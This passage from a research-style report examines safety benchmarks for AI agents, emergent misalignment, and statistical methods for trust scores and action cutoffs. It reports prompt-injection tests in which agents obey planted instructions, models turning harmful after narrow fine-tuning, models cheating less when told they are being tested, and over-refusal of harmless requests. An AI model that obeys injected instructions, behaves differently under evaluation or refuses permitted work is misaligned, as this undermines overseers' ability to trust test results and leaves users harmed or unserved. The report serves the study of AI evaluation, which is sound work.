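Petrova and Burden also checked whether the factor was simply capability under another name. Across 19 of the models, it had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Capability therefore accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor, leaving nearly half unexplained. Measurements meant to capture safety can easily reflect size or ability instead. In an audit described in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), scores for how realistic a scenario was varied strongly with model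 size but did not separate safe models from versions with their refusals removed.

The rest of the factor might arise because a developer that trains hard against deception probably also trains hard against manipulation and privacy leaks. Petrova and Burden accept that this could produce the correlations without any deeper link between the behaviours. The correlations would then last only as long as developers kept improving all the behaviours together. If a developer trained only for the most visible ones, its agents' average score would overstate how well they behaved on the rest.

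### One factor in refusals, three across safety tests

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a narrower kind of conduct, refusing harmful prompts. The researchers gave 61 model configurations 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each. The prompts covered 18 kinds of harm, and models that refused one kind generally refused the others. The researchers required the first component to be at least 3 times as large as the second before treating refusal as one dimension, and it was 7.37 times as large. On another set of prompts the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

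The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models run at different settings, so the sample is effectively smaller than 61. Every prompt also tested only refusal. The study is good evidence that models that refuse to help with theft also tend to refuse to help with weapons, but it doesn't show whether those models also report accurately or use tools carefully. Even a single score for refusals would leave out differences that matter to users. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, while others did worst in languages such as Swahili or Javanese.

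A larger comparison, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), found more than one factor across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors accounted for 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. Stricter models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so a higher score on this factor doesn't simply mean better conduct.

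TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, belonged to another factor, which had a correlation of 0.01 with strictness. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that refusals of different harms are correlated, since refusals can form one dimension and truthfulness another. The result is harder to reconcile with Petrova and Burden, whose general factor had high loadings for both honesty and refusing harmful content.

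### Agent benchmarks that rank the same models differently

The evidence for a general factor comes mostly from conversations. Two studies that used agent benchmarks found far less agreement.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one agent-safety score can replace another when a developer chooses a model. Its main comparison tested the same 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent plants instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and decide which were unsafe. For R-Judge, the comparison used the share of harmless records that the model judged harmless.

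The rankings had little in common. Correlations were 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. In a wider analysis that included two tests of knowledge, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis retained no factor.

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but the worst R-Judge score, 0.04, because it called almost every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may also overstate its safety. The benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything, much like the models that AgentAudit labelled safe by incompetence.

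Wang and colleagues did not expect these benchmarks to agree, because the benchmarks test different things. They also consider 18 models too few to establish a hidden structure. Their results therefore don't rule out a general factor, but they do show that replacing one safety score with another can change which model a developer picks. Agreement was much better when two tests measured nearly the same conduct. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models.

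*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm; InjecAgent; AgentDojo, a second test of planted instructions; and ODCV-Bench, which pressures an agent to hit a target and records whether it breaks rules to do so. Higher numbers in the table mean less safe conduct.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
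|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

On these figures, GPT-5.4 is a real example of agent A, because it did well on most tests but very badly on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 12 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance.

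The strongest correlation between any two of the benchmarks was −0.53. Models that followed more planted instructions in AgentDojo broke fewer rules in ODCV-Bench. The correlation was not statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for testing six pairs of benchmarks. If all six pairs were unrelated, the chance of at least one correlation this strong would be about 9%. The result is therefore weak evidence for a trade-off in which obedient agents follow both their operator's rules and an attacker's instructions.

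A more serious weakness of the study is that AgentDojo and InjecAgent disagree, even though both measure resistance to planted instructions. GPT-5.4 obeyed every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. InjecAgent also gave ten of the 12 models a score of zero, so it could hardly rank them. Because two tests of the same conduct disagree this badly, disagreement between tests of different kinds of conduct is weak evidence that those kinds are unrelated.

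### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict probably comes from how researchers marked the tests. Petrova and Burden used one main judge and one scale for all 37 behaviours. If a judge gives higher marks to a certain style of answer, models with that style gain on every behaviour, and the marks correlate even if the behaviours don't. On about 450 conversations, judge models from OpenAI and Google gave marks broadly similar to those of the Claude judge, which showed almost no sign of favouring Claude models. That makes favouritism unlikely, but all three judges could still give higher marks to the same style.

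Across 50 conversations, the judge's marks correlated at 0.84 with the average human mark. But when the judge and the human raters listed the specific failures they had seen, their lists overlapped by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives some reason for concern that the marks follow a general impression, though unclear descriptions of the failures would produce the same result.

The AgentDojo results also suggest that a shared format increases agreement. Li and colleagues ranked the models separately in each of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel service, and four of the five rankings correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.92. The agreement disappeared when they moved to another benchmark.

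Tool use may also weaken links that exist in conversation. A model can learn to refuse a user's harmful request and still obey a planted instruction, because the instruction arrives inside a document it is supposed to use. More capable models behaved better in Petrova and Burden's scenarios, but capability can also make an agent more dangerous once it starts on a harmful task. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models, so capability may have little consistent effect there.

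The samples are small enough for chance to create or remove a pattern. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study are a better sample, but many are related models from the same developer.

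Random variation in a model's answers can also hide a real factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated models with one true underlying dimension. The first component captured only 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, but 73% with ten. Random variation is unlikely to explain the disagreement that Wang and colleagues found, because when they split each of their three main benchmarks in half, the two halves gave nearly the same results.

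Correlations also depend on the range of models tested. Petrova and Burden included models with overall marks from 2.92 to 4.66, and large differences in general quality push correlations up. An operator choosing among only the best agents has already removed most of those differences, and the overall mark is least informative about the ones that remain. For example, Anthropic's models took first, second and fourth place overall but averaged 3.92 for robustness, against OpenAI's 4.43.

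### Emergent misalignment as evidence for a shared cause

An experiment that changes a single model can establish that different kinds of bad conduct have a common cause, which correlations across models can't. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of author who would write insecure code, and applied it to other subjects.

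An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports that explanation. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training. When they removed the pattern throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. When they added it to a model that had not received the harmful training, the more strongly they added it, the more misalignment rose, up to 45.4%. This is much stronger evidence for a shared cause than any correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the conduct changed too.

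Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, challenge how general emergent misalignment is. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier avoided the problem while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training too long and is usually avoidable.

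Their own medical experiment limits that conclusion. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and early stopping never prevented this without a larger loss of skill. Medical advice is closer to the safety questions in their test, so some of this spread is less surprising. Even if a harmful spread can be avoided, it may still have a shared cause.

In the same study, training did some harm in 15 cases, but only five of them showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. An operator who tracked only general misalignment would have missed eight of the 15 cases, and one who tracked only truthfulness would have missed two.

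Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tracked eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They then compared the results with a misalignment rate from eight standard questions. That rate correlated at 0.84 with the average change in behaviour, so it was a good guide to the overall damage. It was a much worse guide to which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in behaviour profiles unexplained.

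Pairs of trained models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Sampling error alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. Large differences were most often in deception. The single rate accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. After training on insecure code, the models averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18.

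The unevenness may have its own causes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would later behave on individual questions.

Because of the shared cause, an operator whose agent starts deceiving users after an update has good reason to suspect its other conduct and retest everything. Good conduct on one dimension is much weaker evidence of good conduct on the others, as the zero rate after insecure-code training illustrates.

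### From many models to one agent

Even a strong general factor across models doesn't describe how conduct varies within one agent. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, models with better refusals might also be more helpful on average, even if extra refusal training would make a particular model less helpful. An operator who sees an agent's average score rise after an update can't assume every dimension has improved.

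Even if the factor accounts for 60% of the differences between agents on some behaviour, knowing an agent's overall result reduces the typical error in guessing its result on that behaviour by only 37%. The other 40% of the differences includes both measurement error and real strengths and weaknesses, such as the poor resistance to prefill attacks in models that do well elsewhere.

Rare failures also hardly affect the calculation. Petrova and Burden had about 24 scenarios for each behaviour, so a failure that happens once in a thousand cases would have roughly a 2% chance of appearing at least once. The factor therefore describes how common failures go together, and an agent's most damaging failure may be one that none of the tests triggered. Agents with better averages may still have fewer disasters, but correlations among common failures don't establish that.

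Further training makes prediction even harder. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models by rewarding them for pleasing simulated users. Half of these users responded well to political flattery or to harmful encouragement, such as encouragement to take up smoking. The researchers measured how much more flattery or harmful encouragement each model gave these users than the others, and compared this difference with the model's earlier results on seven safety benchmarks.

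Across three settings, this gave 21 correlations, only three of which were statistically significant. Two of those involved a discrimination test. Models that did better on it went on to exploit users less in a therapy setting (−0.64) but more in political conversations (0.65). The models were older, with at most 14 billion parameters, and predicting what a model will do after new training is harder than predicting what it will do unchanged. But developers frequently update the models behind agents, and operators often don't retest afterwards.

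The third significant correlation, at −0.87, was also the strongest. It came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, in a setting where users asked for advice in a tone that invited approval. This test predicted the harm best, and it measured the same weakness that the rewards later exploited.

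## What a score predicts and where to set the cutoff

Like the sycophancy test, a trust score predicts well only if it measures something close to the action being decided on. When it does, an operator can work out the cutoff from the value of the action and the harm a failure would cause. Otherwise, no cutoff will reliably separate the actions to allow from the actions to stop.

### From a score to a probability

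An agent score of 0.78 can be read as a 78% chance only after someone names the event, the type of action and the time period. "The next refund will go to the right customer with probability 99.9%" includes all three, and a shop can check it against its records. The period matters a great deal. If failures are independent, an agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each refund right has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right.

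Test marks need a similar conversion. Agent A resists 35 of every hundred planted instructions, but most real invoices contain none. If one invoice in 1,000 has a hidden payment line, agent A will obey such a line on about 65 of every 100,000 invoices, and agent B on about 20. Their chances of avoiding this fault on a random invoice are therefore 99.935% and 99.98%. The test measured only how the agents respond to an attack, so the shop has to estimate separately how often attacks occur.

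Even "success" is ambiguous when an agent works in many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that earlier methods trained models to predict whether their current answer or step was correct. An operator deciding whether to intervene wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, and an agent can take a sensible step in a task it later fails.

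### Calibration and ranking

Let Y be 1 if an action goes well and 0 if it doesn't. A score s is calibrated if, for every value v that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | s = v) = v

If a score is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the actions with a score of 0.9 go well. To measure how far a score is from perfect calibration, researchers usually group actions with similar scores and find the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The result is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated score.

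A score ranks actions well if those that go well tend to have higher scores than those that go badly. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but ruins calibration, so *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a study of whether agents know which tasks are feasible, reports the two separately.

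Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that were poor at both. Three models attempted 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
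| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Overconfidence is easy to correct if the operator has past results. A standard rescaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates would mostly be close to 35% whether the code worked or not, so an operator could hardly use them to choose which code to accept.

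Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 0.11 for working code and 0.12 for faulty code, so the prompt made it more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16, which raised its AUROC to 0.64, though 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. Consulting several models helped little. When the agents made their estimates before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

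### Right on average, wrong for every action

Suppose the shop's agent looks up orders and makes payments, with five reads for every payment. Its reads go well 98% of the time and its payments 50% of the time. The overall success rate is

(5 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.50) / 6 = 0.90

A score of 0.90 for every action is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 8 points too low for every read and 40 points too high for every payment. The errors cancel because there are five times as many reads. If the shop moves the agent to a job with one read per payment, the overall success rate drops to 0.74, even though the agent hasn't changed.

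Scoring reads at 0.98 and payments at 0.50 works much better, because the score is calibrated for each type of action and its AUROC is 0.87 instead of 0.5. But all of that improvement in AUROC comes from ranking reads above payments. Every payment gets the same score, so the AUROC among payments alone is 0.5. A high AUROC across all actions therefore doesn't show that a score can distinguish bad payments from good ones.

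Hathidara found a similar effect in real agents. He trained a small model to predict at each step whether its task would eventually succeed. On simulated web shopping, training raised its AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.80. On simulated household tasks, the formula scored 0.79 and the trained model 0.68. Training did add something, because some ranking ability remained after he removed the effect of step number and length. But the model had mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

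*Multicalibration* is a stricter requirement that rules out the uniform 0.90. A multicalibrated score is calibrated within every group on a list that someone specifies, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the requirement for predictions about people, where a score can be accurate overall but badly wrong for a minority. For an agent, the groups might include payments, actions based on outside documents, and payments based on outside documents.

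The standard measure of error can still be small when a rare group has a large error, because it multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of all actions and then takes the largest result. In the shop, reads give 5/6 × 0.08 and payments give 1/6 × 0.40, both about 0.067. If payments were 1% of actions, the same 40-point error would contribute 0.004, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. An operator who cares about payments needs a separate tolerance for them.

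Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, to keep the error below ε, ordinary calibration needs a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². For multicalibration, the number grows as 1/ε³ if the list of groups may lengthen as ε shrinks. Both rates leave out constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because it is a weak requirement, which even a score that always equals the average success rate satisfies.

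For a short, fixed list of groups, the rate returns to 1/ε², but the number of cells can double with each overlapping group, up to 1,024 for ten groups. Four action types that don't overlap make only four cells. Even so, estimating a payment success rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 384 payments, or about 2,300 actions at the shop's mix. AWS's 50-action window would hold about eight payments at that mix, giving a margin of error of about 35 points either way.

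### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm

An agent's worst failures may never have happened during testing. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

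p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 flawless actions the bound is about 6%, so the agent could still fail about once in every 17 actions. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 actions without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. A shop that pays 40 refunds a day would need just over two years to collect 30,000 of them, and its agent would probably have had several updates by then.

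The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running each of 300 scenarios 100 times produces 30,000 results, but they provide little evidence of how the agent would act in a 301st.

Breaking the harm into parts can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the agent can do the harm only by obeying one. To keep the harm below 1 in 10,000 invoices, the agent must obey fewer than one in ten planted instructions. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials with planted instructions are enough to show that. The smaller number of trials is enough only if the evaluator knows how common attacks are and uses test attacks as good as the real ones, which attackers will try to improve. Even so, the reduction is a strong practical reason to measure dimensions separately.

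### When models recognise a test

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in live use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and agents' work into tests and real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity.

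A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The best evidence that some do is a small experiment by peralice (2026), who calls it very tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only dropped from 57% to 53%. If a gate required honest conduct in 90% of cases, Fable 5.2 would pass only with the added line.

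OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks where the agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose, which suggests that some failures came from misunderstanding the test.

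An operator therefore can't fix the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every test result, because some results may need to be raised instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A more common response is to collect other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.

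Records of real use can't show how an action would have turned out if the gate blocked it. In AWS's design, a new agent first gets permission to write data based on a score that comes entirely from reading and listing. Supervised trials can fill this gap by having the agent propose payments and a member of staff record whether each one would have been right.

### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, and blocking it brings neither. If p is the probability that it goes well, allowing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is at least zero when

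p ≥ L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the cutoff. With B set to 1, it rises quickly with the size of the loss:

| Loss if the action goes badly | Cutoff | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |

The formula can be used to calculate the loss from giving reads and payments the same score of 0.90. Suppose a bad read or a bad payment does 9 times as much harm as a good one does good, which makes the cutoff 0.90. The gate then allows every read and payment. If the benefit of a good action is 1, each read gains 0.80 on average and each payment loses 4, so five reads and one payment together gain nothing. A gate with separate scores would allow the reads and stop the payment, for a gain of 4.

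The cutoff also depends on the amount of the payment. If settling a complaint is worth $20 to the shop and a mistaken refund costs it the full amount, the cutoff is 0.5 for a $20 refund and 0.92 for a $240 refund. An agent with a 0.8 chance of being right should pay the first and not the second.

Many gates can also send the action to a person for review. Suppose a review costs $2, catches every mistaken refund and approves every correct one. Letting the agent act alone on the $240 refund is then best only if the expected loss, (1 − p) × $240, is below $2, so p must be above 0.992. Review is better than blocking whenever p is above 0.10. With a cheap, reliable reviewer, the cutoff for acting alone should be much stricter, and the gate should block actions outright only at much lower values of p.

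Real reviewers miss some mistakes. If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of mistaken refunds, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command, review would be the best choice only when p was between about 0.92 and 0.94. Escalation in a three-level gate is useful only if the reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify their time, however many actions the gate escalates.

None of this works directly with a score like AWS's 71 out of 100, because 0.71 isn't the probability of anything. An operator with enough past outcomes can look up how often actions went well at each score and use those frequencies in the formula. If all the actions have the same stakes and the score ranks them well, the operator can skip this step and put the cutoff where past results become acceptable.

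### When one number is enough

A single score and a single cutoff are enough when the gate depends on one outcome, the benefit and the loss are known and constant, and the probability holds for the action being considered. An agent that only pays $20 refunds, always to the same kind of customer and on the same kind of evidence, could meet all these conditions. Lending comes fairly close, since a lender mainly wants to know whether a borrower will repay.

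If only the stakes vary, the operator can keep the score and change the cutoff. For example, the operator can use one calibrated probability for both the $20 and the $240 refund.

If the probabilities vary by action type, extra cutoffs don't solve the problem. A second agent whose reads go well 88.2% of the time and whose payments go well 99% of the time would also average 0.90 if it made five reads per payment. The shop would want the second agent to make payments and the first not to, but no payment cutoff can separate two agents with the same score. The shop needs a separate score for payments. Whether real agents differ this much from task to task is an empirical question.

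An operator can combine several possible harms into a single number. If a payment might go to the wrong account or expose private data, the operator can multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, add the results and compare the total with the expected benefit. A gate can use this total as easily as a trust score. But the total describes a proposed action, not the agent, and calculating it requires the separate probabilities that a trust score has already combined.

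### Agents without a record

A new agent has no successes or failures from which to estimate a probability. Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple starting point. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the chance of success on the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 0.5 for an agent with no record. If every trial succeeds, the estimate reaches 0.99 after 98 trials and 0.9999 after 9,998. The rule of three requires more trials to reach the same levels because it uses the highest plausible failure rate, while Laplace's rule gives an average estimate. Laplace's rule also starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and the records of similar agents would usually be a better guide.

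*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for Know Your Agents, is an open-source framework published in May 2026. It keeps a trust counter for each agent, which starts at 50 out of 100 and drops by 3 points when the agent tries a tool outside its permitted list, by 10 for a data leak and by 15 for reaching into another customer's data. Twelve attempts at forbidden tools take a new agent down to 14, where KYA classes it as blocked. The label for a score of 50 is "neutral", so a new agent gets the same label as one whose long and mixed record has brought it to 50.

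KYA also computes a risk score from the agent's design, on which higher numbers mean *more* risk. An agent less than seven days old gets 8 extra points, which disappear after the first week even if it has done nothing. Missing audit evidence also adds points. But when one agent passes work to another, KYA adds points for the risk of relying on the second agent only once it has observations of that agent. This avoids penalising people for using new agents, but an untested second agent adds nothing to this part of the score.

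### False alarms when harm is rare

KYA blocked or flagged 89% of the 1,200 adversarial probes that Quadri ran against it. In live use, most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a check with the same detection rate also flags 1% of harmless actions. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the check flags 89 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

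Whether the alarms are useful depends on the stakes. A flagged action still has a 99.1% chance of being harmless. If the harm from a harmful action is 99 times the benefit of a harmless one, the cutoff is 0.99, and the gate should let the flagged action through. If the harm is 9,999 times the benefit, the gate should stop it, even though that means blocking roughly 10,000 harmless actions to prevent 89 harmful ones. An operator who knows only the detection rate can't tell which situation applies.

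### Agents near a boundary

With a well-chosen cutoff, the sudden change in treatment there does little harm, because an action exactly at the cutoff is worth the same whether the gate allows it or not. Allowing an action is worth (p − c) × (L + B), where c is the cutoff, so a mistake near the cutoff loses more as the stakes rise. When B and L are both 1, overestimating p by one percentage point at the cutoff loses 0.02. When B is still 1 but L is 9,999, and an agent with a true p of 0.999 scores 0.9999, each action it takes loses 9 times the benefit on average. High-stakes gates therefore need far more precise probabilities than low-stakes ones.

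This reassurance applies only to a cutoff derived from probabilities and costs. KYA's risk score has four bands: low (0–29), medium (30–59), high (60–84) and critical (85 and above). Medium-risk agents run with standard monitoring, high-risk agents go into a queue for closer review, and critical-risk agents need explicit approval. Quadri says the weights come from governance literature, testing and expert judgement, and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real incidents.

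His main example is a bank with four agents that process loan applications. The Loan Triage agent, which coordinates the others, scores 61. Eight of those points are a premium for passing work to a high-risk agent. Without them it would score 53, which is medium. The reason for the premium is sound, since attackers can reach a well-designed agent through a weaker one it relies on. But a premium of 1 point would have kept the agent in the medium band, while 7 points would have put it in the high band, and there is no incident data to choose between them.

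Multipliers for dangerous combinations of features can move agents' scores further. In Quadri's test of six imaginary agents, the multipliers pushed two into a higher band. The score of one agent that ran code in response to users' input rose from 63 to 94.

The examples also show how easily an agent can end up on the wrong side of a cutoff. Quadri gives the bank's Risk Review agent a score of 77, in the high band. But the four factors whose points he lists add up to 68, and the 1.25 multiplier brings that to 85, the lowest critical score, before counting any factors he leaves out. In a similar hospital example, an agent that suggests diagnoses scores 84, and Quadri labels it critical although that band starts at 85. Under KYA's default policy, that one point determines whether the agent needs explicit approval.

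## Credit scoring: one number for one predicted outcome

A credit score can work as a single number because it predicts one kind of event. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the FICO score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any of their debts, typically within the next 18 to 24 months. Unlike KYA's designer, lenders fit their weights to real outcomes, the repayment records of very large numbers of people. Credit bureaus, the model for AGTP-TRUST, keep those records.

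### Fitting a score to repayment records

Commercial formulas are mostly secret, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built its own score for this report and published the steps. Its researchers took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people in June 2003 and checked their records again 18 months later. They counted a person as bad if any account had gone at least 90 days overdue or ended in bankruptcy, repossession or collection. They counted a person as good if every account had been paid on time, or if only one had been late and by no more than 30 days, and they left out everyone in between.

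They started with 312 facts about each record, such as the age of the oldest account. A computer procedure picked the fact that best predicted who would go bad, then kept adding whichever fact most improved the prediction until another would hardly help. This left 19 facts, spread over three formulas, each for people with a different kind of record.

| Kind of record | Share of people | Went bad within 18 months | Separation of good from bad |
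|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts or fewer (a "thin file") | 9.9% | 34.8% | 72.3 |
| Three or more accounts, no serious blemish | 58.9% | 7.4% | 53.4 |
| Three or more accounts, serious blemish | 31.2% | 64.7% | 61.7 |

The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible cutoffs, between the percentage of bad payers who score below the cutoff and the percentage of good payers who do. It ranges from 0 for a useless scoring system to 100 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

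It was 73.0 for everyone together, which people in the industry considered normal. That is higher than in any of the three groups because much of the separation comes from distinguishing people with blemished records from people with clean ones, just as ranking reads above payments raised the AUROC of the shop's agent. The score does less well among people with clean records. The 73.0 also leaves out about 32,000 people who had scores but counted as neither good nor bad, who are presumably among the hardest to predict.

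The Federal Reserve used repayment data to estimate how much an unpaid debt should count. In the thin-file formula, having five or more serious blemishes lowers a person's score by 425 points out of 1,000. That reflects how much worse such people repaid than people who were the same on the other facts in the formula. Nag and colleagues, by contrast, chose AgentAudit's weights by judgement. An estimated weight can be wrong too, but anyone with new repayment data can check it.

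People still use judgement to choose the event, the period and the list of facts. An estimated weight also doesn't measure how important a fact is. Facts in a credit record overlap, so one that predicts well alone may get almost no points once a similar fact is in the formula.

### From odds to points

Most commercial models predict the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of good payers for every bad one. A lender then converts this to points. By default, *scale_double_odds*, a function in a free software package for building credit scores, assigns 600 points to odds of 50 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. According to its documentation, the conversion makes scores easier to read but does not improve prediction.

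The score has the form

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the logarithm, and this must be worth 20 points, so the factor is 20 / ln 2 = 28.85. At odds of 50 to 1 the score must be 600, so the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1. That gives

score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

| Score | Odds of good to bad | Chance of going bad |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
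| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 620 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 640 | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 700 | 1,600 to 1 | 0.06% |

These settings are only a convention. FICO's most common scale runs from 300 to 850, and this formula doesn't convert its points.

On a logarithmic scale, a fact that multiplies the odds of repayment adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. If a fact that halves the odds subtracts 20 points, one that raises them by 41% adds about 10, so two of those make up the loss. Gains also offset losses in an average of an agent's marks. But if the credit model is right, a borrower who loses 20 points and gains 20 elsewhere is exactly as likely to repay as before. No one has shown anything similar for AgentAudit's weights.

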